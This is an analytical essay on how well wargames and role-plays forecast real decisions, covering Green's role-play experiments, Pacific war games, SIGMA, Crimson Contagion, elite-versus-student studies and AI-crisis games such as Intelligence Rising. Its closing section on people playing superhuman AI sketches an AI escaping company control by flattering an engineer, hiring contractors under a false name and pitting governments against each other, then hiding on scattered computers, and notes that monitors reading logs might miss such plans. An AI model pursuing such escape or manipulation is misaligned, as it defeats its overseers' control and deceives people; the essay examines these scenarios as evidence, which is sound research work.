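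A more serious worry is that advocates of role-playing did most of the testing. Armstrong ran the early experiments and has promoted the method to business readers through Knowledge at Wharton. In his 2002 commentary, he says he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper because it broke every rule of Armstrong's "Author's Formula" for papers, for example by challenging existing beliefs, using simple methods and explaining everything clearly. With the editor's permission, Armstrong told Green beforehand that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. Armstrong also called for a believer in game theory to repeat the work, as did Green in his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002). Three years later, Green could find no comparison of this kind except his own and Armstrong's.

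### Tests with language models

Language models could make replication much cheaper, because a researcher could run a simulated conflict thousands of times without recruiting anyone. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the briefings and action menus from four simulations that American graduate students had already played. The simulations covered the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. In their explanations, the models emphasised cooperation and stability and reasoned little about how to defeat an adversary.

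These percentages compare models with students rather than with what governments did, so they do not measure predictive validity. A model could differ from the students and be closer to the real decision. Another class of students might also have disagreed with the first. A direct test would have models play both sides of conflicts like those Green used, though the models' training data may include the outcomes of well-known ones.

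### What carries over to an AI crisis

The results are most relevant to parts of an AI crisis that resemble the conflicts Green used. Armstrong recommends role-playing when two parties are in conflict, the changes are large and there are few similar events to learn from. Negotiations between Washington and Beijing over inspecting each other's data centres would fit that description. The closest of Green's eight cases is the Euphrates dispute, in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam and both armies massed at the border. Nine of ten student groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water.

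In 1999 the New Zealand government was splitting up its electricity generator, a situation with no precedent. A rival company, Contact Energy, had its executives role-play the managers who would compete in the new market. They behaved so differently from what they had expected that they ignored the results. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is an anecdote about a single success, recalled afterwards, but the executives had reason to remember it because ignoring the exercise had cost them money.

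Many AI games have far more parties than a pay dispute. Armstrong thinks role-playing loses its advantage when there are many parties, and cites the mock conventions at Washington and Lee University, where students play the delegates who choose a party's presidential candidate. The students picked the eventual nominee in 13 of 18 attempts up to 1984. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times. The AI Futures Project's game has up to fourteen players, which puts it between a pay dispute and a convention in number of parties. RAND's "Day After" exercises put everyone on the same side, so they are closer to Panalba, the case that Green and Armstrong set aside.

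The experiments also avoided several problems that make AI games hard to trust. Their opening situations were real, so nobody had to assume how fast a technology would progress. All the roles were human. Since each conflict ended with a decision, nobody had to judge whether a cyberattack would work or what an AI would do next. Of the eight premises behind a forecast from an AI game, the experiments mainly test the two about people: that players resemble the real actors, and that they behave in the game as they would in reality. Even for these two, the test was limited because players chose from a list of three to six possible endings, and nobody can yet write a reliable list of the ways an AI crisis might end.

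Researchers could reduce some of this distance by testing the method on unresolved AI disputes, such as one between a developer and a regulator. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions for a forecast, half with one description of the conflict and half with another, to see whether the wording changes the result. If the researchers published the forecast before the dispute ended, as Armstrong did with the football strike, hindsight could not explain its success.

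## What past wargames foresaw and missed

Green's role-plays were easy to score because each ended with a choice from a short written list. Large wargames are harder to score because they end with a story, and people usually decide years later which parts came true.

### What a fair score needs

To count as a prediction, a claim has to be on record before the event and specific enough to turn out wrong. "China will steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030" is specific enough, while "Espionage will play a role" is so vague that it could hardly turn out wrong.

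The score also has to cover every game, including the ones people have forgotten. Military writers still retell Japan's game before the Battle of Midway, but few discuss games whose disasters never happened. To use invented numbers, suppose researchers list 100 events that might happen in a coming war, then run a series of games in which 60 of them occur at least once. After the war, they count the events that happened.

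| | Happened in the war | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred in a game | 12 | 48 |
| Did not occur in a game | 8 | 32 |

Of the 60 events that came up in the games, 12 happened, as did 8 of the other 40, a rate of 20% in both groups. Knowing that an event had come up in a game would therefore not have helped anyone guess whether it would happen. Yet an organiser could truthfully publish an impressive list of the 12 events that players had anticipated. The bottom right cell, which counts events that neither came up in a game nor happened, can't be filled in without a list written in advance, because the number of such events is otherwise unlimited.

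Finally, the games have to predict events better than informed people who haven't played them. If officials who had never played would have named the same events, the games were accurate but added nothing. The students at Armstrong's mock conventions, for example, did no better than opinion polls. The best-known historical cases all fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### The Pacific war at the Naval War College

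Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College spent much of their course wargaming a conflict with Japan. One of them was Chester Nimitz, who later commanded the Pacific Fleet. In *An Address to Naval War College*, Nimitz (1960) told students that so many people had fought this war in the game rooms, in so many ways, that nothing in the real one had surprised him, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics".

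Nimitz made the remark fifteen years after the war to an audience at his old college, and a writer in *Sea History* (2020) thinks he was trying to please them. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, calls the remark an overstatement, even though he wants the Navy to play more games of this kind.

Even taken literally, Nimitz's remark means only that the games covered a wide range of events, not that they showed which events were likely. Covering everything is not very difficult with enough games. An event with only a 2% chance of turning up in any one game has an 87% chance of turning up at least once in a hundred games.

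The fullest account is by the naval historian Norman Friedman. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the American victory. He compares them to an encyclopedia of the kinds of warfare that might occur in the Pacific, including carrier battles and night fights between cruisers. But *Winning a Future War* also describes important things that the games left out:

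- Carriers never displaced battleships as the most important ships in the fleet. The College's estimates of what weapons could do implied that sinking a battleship would still take heavy guns or torpedoes, and that aircraft would seldom launch the torpedoes.
- No game had Germany overrunning western Europe and so exposing the Asian colonies of the defeated countries to Japan. Nor did any game require the United States to split its fleet between two oceans to meet threats in both.
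- Guadalcanal and the rest of the Solomon Islands hardly featured, because nobody had imagined the kind of alliance that would lead the United States to defend Australia.

Some of the successes were also partial, because the games anticipated a type of battle without reproducing its confusion. Players had fought night cruiser battles, so Nimitz could fairly count the ones in the Solomons in 1942 and 1943 as expected. But the rules were so complicated that play was slow, and players had far more time to think than a captain under fire. Friedman considers this perhaps the greatest gap in the simulations, and says full-scale exercises did not fill it, particularly for those night battles.

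The clearest miss was the flight-deck cruiser, which was half cruiser and half aircraft carrier. Players used these ships in games, and supporters drew on simulated wars with Japan to argue that the fleet needed them. A model ship on a game floor can launch its aircraft however short its deck is, but in 1934 the fleet's commander, Admiral Reeves, objected that a 200-foot deck would restrict flying "to an intolerable extent". Pilots were already crashing on carriers with much longer decks. The Navy kept returning to the idea until 1940 but never built one.

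### The game that changed the war plan

The College's most influential game exposed a flaw in a war plan rather than predicting an event. Until 1933, the American plan was to steam straight across the Pacific and relieve the Philippines. In that year's final game, the American side won the sea battle, as it usually did, but most of its battleships had taken damage below the waterline. According to Friedman in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution webinar on the College's games, the evaluator, Captain van Auken, concluded that the damaged ships would sink at anchor once their pumps gave out, because the fleet had no dry docks in the Philippines. The Japanese, meanwhile, would go home for repairs and come back to win.

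The head of the Navy read van Auken's account and changed the plan to an advance in steps, taking bases along the way, which the Navy carried out from 1943 to 1945. We cannot tell from the war whether van Auken was right about the old plan, because the fleet never tried it. But his argument did not depend on the players resembling Japanese admirals. Anyone who accepted the game's damage estimate could check his argument by finding out where the dry docks were.

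Some of the bad news was already known. In the game, the Japanese took Manila before the American fleet could arrive, and an army officer remarked afterwards that the Navy had been fooling itself about this for years. The game was useful because it brought the problem to someone who could act on it. This was unusual, since the Navy often overlooked or dismissed the College's games, according to a Hoover Institution essay on how they gained influence.

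The games also influenced how the Navy fought the war. Hanley reports that 99% of the Navy's admirals were College graduates by the start of the Second World War. Friedman notes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that only graduates could join the division that wrote the war plans. Officers who had practised an advance across the Pacific then planned and led one, which helps explain why the American side of the war resembled the games.

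The Japanese side is a better test, and the College got part of it right. Its players tried many possible Japanese strategies and concluded that Japan would probably wear down the American fleet on its way west, and attrition was central to Japanese planning. Friedman still thinks that predicting a foreign government's behaviour is the hardest use of a game. He asks whether American officials could have guessed that Japan would start a war in 1941 that its own analysts expected it to lose. The College did not try to answer that kind of question, but people use many AI games to do so, for instance to judge whether a government that is losing a technology race would attack.

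More generally, Hanley thinks that games have a good record of identifying the factors that govern battles and campaigns, but that using them to predict who will win an engagement is "exceedingly problematic". The dry docks are a good example of a game identifying such a factor.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games, played between 1962 and 1967, come closer to a fair test because their organisers wrote reports at the time. The April 1964 game tested America's proposed strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. The players came from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and formed three teams of about fifteen. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third played China. According to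 a Hoover Institution discussion of the games, a control team of experts decided the results of their moves.

American planners hoped that bombing would destroy important targets, lower the Viet Cong's morale and eventually bring down North Vietnam's government. The bombing did not work in the game, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. The game's director wrote in 1964 that the North could probably withstand whatever air attacks and commando raids South Vietnam could carry out, and still keep up the pressure in the South.

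*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), published in the *Los Angeles Times*, describes a second game, played a few months before the sustained bombing of the North began. The surviving evidence does not fully support the headline. The director's note from the April game was about the raids that South Vietnam could carry out at that moment, whereas the United States later bombed with its own aircraft for years. The later games did not settle the matter either, since in 1966 the American team and the control team were still arguing about when and how bombing might bring the North to negotiate.

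A larger problem is that many people in Washington already expected bombing to fail. Ford, a former CIA officer, shows in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that CIA analysts continually doubted whether more American military pressure could win the war by itself, and he traces that pessimism back over decades in *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam*. Intelligence officials played in SIGMA, and experts decided what the bombing achieved in the games, so the results may partly have repeated what such people already believed. If so, anyone who had read the CIA's estimates should not have counted the games as an independent warning.

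Policy did not change, because policymakers had already largely decided. According to Ford, between 1962 and 1965 senior policymakers were moving the government towards bombing the North because they were convinced that nothing else could stop morale in South Vietnam from collapsing. They ignored intelligence judgements and game results that did not support this view. A game in which bombing failed was unlikely to persuade anyone who thought every alternative would fail sooner.

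Besides the games, officials ignored RAND when it told the White House during the war that bombing the countryside was driving villagers and the Viet Cong closer together, according to speakers at a Hoover Institution event. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the political scientists who defend games as tests of theories, warned the same audience against valuing the SIGMA games simply because they had predicted the future correctly. That is sensible advice about what games are for, but anyone who cites SIGMA as proof that games can predict still has to show how accurate the games' predictions were.

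### A pandemic exercise before COVID-19

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a new influenza virus that travellers bring home from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. The department's draft report of October 2019 described federal agencies competing over who was in charge, states and hospitals struggling to find out what equipment they could get, and cities making their own decisions about closing schools. By the time *The New York Times* revealed the report in March 2020, all of these problems had appeared in the US response to COVID-19.

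The pandemic and its death toll were scenario premises, so neither counts as a prediction. COVID-19 has since killed more than 1.1 million Americans by the official count, but that is not evidence against the exercise. Its findings about coordination are much better evidence because they came from how the participants behaved, many of whom worked for the same agencies, states and hospitals that had to respond a few months later. Few wargames have players so close to the people they represent.

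It is less clear how much the exercise added to what officials could have known without it. The government had used up much of its stock of masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them, so an inventory would have shown that a shortage was coming. The disputes over leadership were harder to detect from documents, and an exercise is a natural way to expose them.

The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case about three months after the draft report. That was too soon to have built mask factories, but it may have left time to agree on who would lead the response. In March 2020, with the emergency already under way, the White House moved the lead role from the health department to FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

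### The technology tree in *Intelligence Rising*

AI games are too recent to have much of a record, but the technology tree that the designers of *Intelligence Rising* drew up in 2020 can already be compared with events. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Each lane has numbered levels, and at the fourth, players can build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge the tree and the game's mechanics "a surprisingly reasonable approximation" of progress up to 2024.

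The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would leave thinking it might be faster than they had expected. The shorter timescale also kept the geopolitics familiar. Actual progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates.

The designers' real forecast of AI's speed was the slower one, and it was wrong, although the game happened to turn out well. In 2022, AI experts and professional forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. Almost any scenario somewhat faster than expert opinion would have looked good by 2024, whatever the reason for speeding it up.

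The tree's structure may deserve more credit, since the designers meant it to be fairly accurate over the coming decades. But they judged its accuracy themselves and did not publish a list matching each level to a real system and a date. The test period, 2020 to 2024, is also short. It covers only two of the game's two-year turns and includes none of the AI at the top of the tree.

The designers wrote the tree before anyone played. If it is accurate, that is evidence of their knowledge of AI, not of players' ability to foresee what governments and companies will do.

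The designers also failed to foresee which companies would lead AI development. Players ran large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks and had no part in the larger story. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that by 2024 small start-ups were developing the most innovative AI and the best products. The game did not model the growing role of Sam Altman at OpenAI, or the rise of companies that released their models openly.

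The designers left these players out because, in early, unstructured versions of the game, teams without advanced AI research of their own or direct power to regulate it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome. That was a reasonable lesson about actors who stay small, but the designers could not use it to predict which small companies would grow. They chose Microsoft largely because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so they had noticed OpenAI but assumed that the partnership would last.

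### Slow governments, in the game and in 2026

Patterns that recur in play are a better test of the game. One is that governments are slow and mostly reactive. The game's global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and has typically fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody has dealt with the effects of new AI or because the United States and China have clashed.

Part of this comes from the rules, under which companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early. The players could have acted early, but in most games they did not do enough. Even when companies were close to building the most powerful AI, some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance.

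This pattern can now be compared with real government actions. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US government came to control the release of some models without a licensing law. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of a model at the government's request.

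This could be seen as reactive, which would count in the game's favor, because officials stepped in after Anthropic's models were already available. It could also count against the game, because examining models before release is an attempt to act early, and taking two leading products off the market is not timid. Players for the US government very rarely used emergency powers to take control of a company, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the firms had become too powerful for that. Forcing a company to withdraw its models is a milder step than taking it over, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal contradicts this result.

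The people making all of these comparisons already know what happened and can choose which details to emphasise. Most people would also have predicted "slow and reactive" without playing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves note that regulators took a long time to catch up with cars and social media.

Other patterns from the game would be easier to score. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to seize Taiwan's leading chip factories, mainly to get computing power. It will be clear whether this has happened by 2035. Forecasters who have never played could record now how likely they think it is, both overall and if the kind of AI race that the game assumes takes place.

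## Whether the players resemble the real decision-makers

Someone who plays the US president in a game about AI can differ from a real president in background, knowledge and the pressures they face. A 26-year-old graduate student from London, for example, is younger than any president has been, grew up in another country and may have different politics. She does not know what American intelligence agencies can do, or what China's leader said in his last phone call to Washington. She also feels none of the pressures of the office, such as a party that expects her to win the next election, a defence secretary who threatens to resign or a court that can block her orders.

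Organisers can fix some of this by recruiting older players or more Americans, writing longer briefings, and adding rules for elections or for opposition in Congress. They can also invite real officials, but an official usually plays someone more senior, and so still has to imagine holding that job.

The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a guide for policymakers, recommends players whose expertise and demographics mirror those of real decision-makers. That advice is hard to follow because senior people have little time, while students are easy to find. Researchers have tried to measure how much the choice of players matters by giving the same decisions to senior people and students.

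### Experiments on elites and the public

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 26 studies. In each study, researchers had given the same experiment to ordinary people and to political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The researchers randomly varied some detail, such as (to invent an example) whether a hostile country was a democracy. Kertzer asked whether the treatment effect, meaning how much the change moved people's answers, differed between elites and the public.

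In most of his comparisons, Kertzer detected no statistically significant difference between elites and the public. He found one in 39 of 162 comparisons, and in only 19 after correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reanalyzed his data.

However, a result like that could mean either that elites and the public respond alike or that neither group responds at all. If nobody notices the detail that the researchers changed, the effect is zero for everyone and the groups match perfectly. Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 comparisons that they thought did not belong, such as placebo treatments, and combined similar ones. They then looked separately at the treatments that had clearly affected somebody.

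| Treatments compared | Number | Share with a significant gap between elites and public |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full collection | 162 | 12% |
| After removing some and combining others | 90 | 23% |
| Those that clearly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Those that clearly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap. An experiment is more likely to be included in them if chance has inflated one group's response, which also makes the two groups look further apart. Guntermann and Lenz also think 28 and 30 treatments are too few for strong conclusions, and judge that Kertzer's main finding survives their checks. Still, few of his 162 comparisons could have provided much evidence about how elites and the public differ.

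Kertzer also compared how foreign policy leaders and the American public answered 1,504 foreign policy questions that pollsters put to both groups between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly, was as low as 0.38 in 2016. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it was between 0.76 and 0.90 in every survey round. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the kind of people who become leaders rather than from what they learn on the job.

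Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a blog post about Kertzer's paper, concluded that the paper's findings lower the value of expertise. That may be right, but it doesn't justify filling a game with whoever is available, because if demographics explain much of the gap between elites and the public, players in their twenties may differ from a cabinet even if expertise counts for little.

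Holding office may also affect people's decisions. Curtis Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all of them similarly willing to entrench their own party in power. But politicians running in highly competitive districts were among the most willing. Someone playing a senator in an exercise has no seat to lose, even if they share a real senator's opinions.

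### The same response from a different starting point

In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave a counterterrorism problem to a group of military officers and then to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers were also more willing to accept an option that was good enough, while the students did more to look for the best one.

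Kertzer's collection includes this experiment, and the two findings don't contradict each other. Mintz and colleagues describe how often each group chose to act, while Kertzer compared treatment effects. Two groups can act at very different rates and still have the same treatment effect.

Suppose again that researchers run a crisis game with and without an AI adviser. In this invented example, 10% of students and 60% of officers order a strike without the adviser, compared with 20% and 70% with it. The adviser raises the rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, so researchers who only want to know whether AI advice makes strikes more likely could save money by using only students. But if they want to know how likely a strike is, using only students would give an estimate 50 percentage points too low.

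Most reported results from AI games are levels, such as how often players race, steal each other's models or reach an agreement. Kertzer's evidence is about treatment effects, so it would be more helpful if organisers ran two versions of a game and compared them.

Guntermann and Lenz do have some evidence that is closer to comparing levels of support. In the control groups, which received no treatment, the decisions and attitudes of elites and the public had a correlation of 0.87. This means that options popular with one group tended to be popular with the other, but not that they were equally popular. If officers were 20 points keener than students on every military action, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

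Even a modest difference between how often players and real leaders make a given choice can grow over a game, because a game is a series of decisions. Imagine a crisis with five moments at which a player could escalate. If real leaders would escalate 5% of the time at each moment, the chance of at least one escalation is 23%. If the players escalate 20% of the time, the chance is 67%. After the first escalation the other side responds, and the rest of the game may have little in common with what real leaders would have faced.

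### Officials and students in nuclear games

The closest comparison to an AI game comes from the Cold War. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of wargames in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war. The officials avoided nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, and partly because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, Pauly used 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found the officials much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

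"Similar" is open to doubt, since a group can look cautious because its scenario gave it no reason to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik complains that Pauly describes most of the scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, restraint would be expected. The game DETEX is better evidence. Its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, but the US players still did not see how bombing would deter further attacks.

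Experts can also differ from one another. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, reports that the organisation's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games, while its social scientists were restrained. But the two groups played games with different designs, so their professions may not explain the difference.

Inexperienced players don't seem to always err in the same direction, which would make their errors harder for analysts to correct. Officers were more willing than students to act against terrorists, while senior officials were less willing than students to use nuclear weapons.

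When a game involves bargaining, novice players might reach either more or fewer agreements than real leaders would. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) reviewed research on experienced elites and concluded that they are likely to bargain more skilfully than people with less relevant experience, but also to be more overconfident. Skill should help Washington and Beijing find a deal on AI if one is possible, but overconfidence could make both governments hold out for too much.

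The same research gives a reason not to treat "American officials" as a single type. Hafner-Burton and colleagues examined how US signals to North Korea changed between 2002 and 2006. They think the varying experience of the people in charge explains the change better than rival accounts such as fatigue from the war in Iraq. This is a plausible reading of a single case, but if it is right, a game with a perfect sample of officials from 2002 could have been a poor guide to the same government four years later.

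Novices can still be useful. Green's role-players were mostly students and forecast well, though many played roles such as union negotiator or company manager.

### The players in *Intelligence Rising*

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unusually open about who played their game. Participants tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America, and groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. University courses and student groups account for 13 of the 43 games, think tanks and charities for seven, and AI companies for four, but there is no separate category for government bodies.

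Five more games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are generally very interested in the risks of AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

In almost every game, at least one actor became a champion of AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this may reflect players' own views or a team's cynical attempt to gain influence. The first explanation is easy to believe given the players' background. People who have chosen a career in AI safety are likely to bring the subject up whether they are playing Microsoft or the Chinese government. A champion would therefore appear in most games regardless of how the real actors would behave, so this result is very weak evidence about those actors.

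No team ever delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. This result is harder to explain by who was playing, because players who cared about safety, and had often spent the game talking about it, released the system anyway. Their bias should have favored delay, so the result deserves more weight than the safety champions do. It may still reflect the rules, which set conditions for winning, more than how real companies behave.

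The players' politics and knowledge could also affect results that look like findings about governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when a US election moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican, trust between countries usually suffered and the game tended to end badly for the world. They also report that even American players were bad at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Republican presidents varied a lot from game to game. The facilitators interpret this as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but it could equally mean that the players did not know how to play one.

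Players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this shows why governments need outside experts early. But a real president has whole departments to draft regulations, while a team in the game has only two or three players. Players with a technical background tended to concentrate on research breakthroughs, and those from policy or business on governance and markets. A government team's apparent lack of imagination might therefore depend on who happened to be on it.

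### Who plays China

Most of the players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable in Western roles than in those of the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that being comfortable in a role does not make a player accurate, so even a confident portrayal of the Chinese government can be wrong.

These players portrayed China as steady and responsible. It acted more predictably than the United States, took AI safety at least as seriously, and worked so closely with its technology company that the two behaved almost as one team. Partly as a result, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

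They may be right about China, but the game is weak evidence for that view. A player who follows American politics every day can easily imagine Congress, the courts and the companies pursuing different goals. Someone who knows Chinese politics mainly from headlines may find it natural to play Beijing as a unified actor. The rules add to the contrast by requiring American elections every two turns.

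Mistakes about China are also less likely to be caught. People in Britain and the United States have a good idea of how a president of either party behaves, so the facilitators noticed that Americans were poor at switching parties. Few people in either country know how members of the Politburo argue in private, so a player may get that wrong without anyone in the room noticing.

Organisers have several ways to check whether players resemble the real decision-makers, but none is conclusive. One is to give the Chinese seat to people who grew up in China in half the runs and to Westerners in the other half. If the two groups decide alike, nationality probably matters little for that decision, but a Chinese student in London may still decide differently from a Politburo member. Past experiments offer little guidance. According to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States*,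 earlier work in international relations usually repeated a single study in one or a few other countries, often with changes to the design.

Specialists on China could also read transcripts without knowing who played and mark the decisions they find implausible. This would catch crude errors, but specialists disagree and can share the same blind spots. A better test would be to repeat Green's experiments with disguised versions of past disputes in which China's decision is now public. If players cannot reproduce what China did about an earlier set of export controls, their decisions are not convincing evidence of what it would do in an AI race.

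### Officials as players

RAND's exercises avoid the problem by having no one play China, so they cannot provide evidence about how China would react. They are better evidence about the home government, as in the FlowGPT exercises, where real officials played their own country's cabinet.

Having government officials as players improves the evidence about what governments know and can do. Shamir and colleagues concluded from the sessions that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. That would be a guess if it came from students, but it is closer to testimony when it comes from people whose own departments might have to produce the assessment. Similarly, Smith and colleagues report that many participants in Robot Insurgency thought current American capabilities could not cope with the attack. The weight of that opinion depends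 on how many of them had worked with those capabilities. Former officials are easier to recruit and may speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, which is a serious problem with a technology that changes in months.

Exercises played by officials are better evidence of what officials would advise than of what a cabinet would decide, because the players do not face the pressures that ministers do. In the FlowGPT scenario, acting against the subsidised developer meant admitting failure and accepting the political damage. A real minister might lose an election or a career over that, but a civil servant playing the minister can treat it as one consideration among several.

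Players in the same game also differ in how closely they resemble the decision-makers they play. In the AI Futures Project's game, an OpenAI researcher who plays the safety team has a role close to her own job. A congressional staffer who plays the president is less like the real one, and whoever plays the AI has no human example to copy. A claim about how companies would behave may therefore be reasonable when a claim about the Chinese government, based on the same game, is not.

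### If nobody has any practice

Nobody has yet managed a crisis of the kind these games describe, so one could argue that there are no experts to recruit and that a student would do as well as a minister. Officials do lack practice, and in the FlowGPT sessions they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Leaders are underprepared even for nuclear crises, which governments have had since the 1940s to prepare for. Anderson (2022) argues in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that senior American leaders, especially civilians, must do more to learn what managing one requires.

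To predict what governments would do, a game needs players who handle the crisis as real leaders would, including their mistakes. The argument would be persuasive if the aim were instead to find players who handle it well. A minister and a student may both be new to the problem and still make different mistakes, because the minister is likely to fall back on habits from earlier emergencies and the student on what she has read about AI.

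Governments employ people who have already done much of what an AI crisis would require, such as negotiating with Beijing, tracing cyberattacks and running emergency meetings. But hardly anyone has had to decide whether to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Whether the players are officials or informed outsiders may matter less for that decision than for a negotiation, where experience seems to change how people bargain.

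Players can even know too much about AI to represent real decision-makers well. A real president may know far less about it than someone who works on AI governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count their participants' AI expertise as a source of realism, and for the company teams it surely is. They also noticed that as players became more knowledgeable, games concentrated on the harder problems of races and coordination. But if every player understands the danger from the start, the game skips the confusion that the European officials went through, and a real government could lose days to that confusion.

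Some leaders may have practised in games before they face a real crisis. According to the Hoover Institution's guide, senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they have played. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had taken part in such games, said that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is only an impression. If today's players later face an AI crisis in office, researchers could test the resemblance directly by comparing their decisions in the crisis with their decisions in the game, as long as organisers have recorded who decided what.

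## People playing superhuman AI

In the AI Futures Project's game, Adler played an AI that became more capable with every turn. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," he wrote afterwards, and he thought a real one would probably have had better plans than any of his.

A person playing a superhuman AI can only think of plans within human reach, and nobody can brief the player on a plan that no human has thought of. A student playing a president has an easier task, because a briefing can give her much of what a president knows, and people who have worked in the White House can point out her mistakes. Playing a superhuman AI is more like being an average chess player asked to play like a grandmaster. He knows the rules and knows that the grandmaster wants to win, but he would have to be a grandmaster to find the moves. A person also cannot work at machine speed or as thousands of copies at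 once.

### The lower-bound argument

Human play can still set a minimum. Suppose the person in the AI role escapes a company's control by flattering an engineer, hiring contractors under a false name and setting two governments against each other. People can do all of these things, so a more capable system should be able to do them too. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The player's own moves brought about the escape, and the adjudicator did not simply grant it.
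2. The people and safeguards that a real AI would face are no harder to get past than the other players were.
3. The real system is at least as good as the player at everything the plan requires.

The first premise fails completely in some runs. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI worldwide by unplugging all the servers. The shutdown took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players counted the game as a loss. In the debrief, most of them agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone through hacking, manipulating people or "something we'd never even think of".

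They may be right, but nobody at the table devised that plan or carried it out. The ending therefore reflects what the players already believed about superintelligence. If they had believed that an AI could not do much with a few scattered computers, they could have counted the same run as a win. The slow shutdown is somewhat better evidence because it emerged during play, although someone still had to decide how long a worldwide shutdown would take.

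In other runs, the adjudicator might assume success for only some of the steps. If the AI's player persuades a rival to form an alliance and the adjudicator then rules that the AI's new computer virus works, the run is evidence about the alliance but not about the virus.

The other players may also miss plans that their real counterparts would catch. In Adler's game, one man represented the whole AI safety field and had to lobby the companies, keep up with the governments and monitor the AI, all in one afternoon. A team whose only job is to read an AI's logs might catch a plan that he missed. But players also know that someone at the table is playing the AI and may have been assigned bad values. Real employees might be less suspicious of a system that has worked well for months, so the game could make an AI's plans seem either easier or harder to catch than they would be in reality.

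A system can also be more capable than a person overall and still be worse at something the plan needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI capabilities progress unevenly, so AI that falls short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. It might write better software than any engineer, for example, but not notice that an official is lying to it. The third premise is true by definition for an AI that surpasses humans at everything. But the AI Futures Project's game opens with an AI defined only as better than any human programmer, and the plan above involves no programming.

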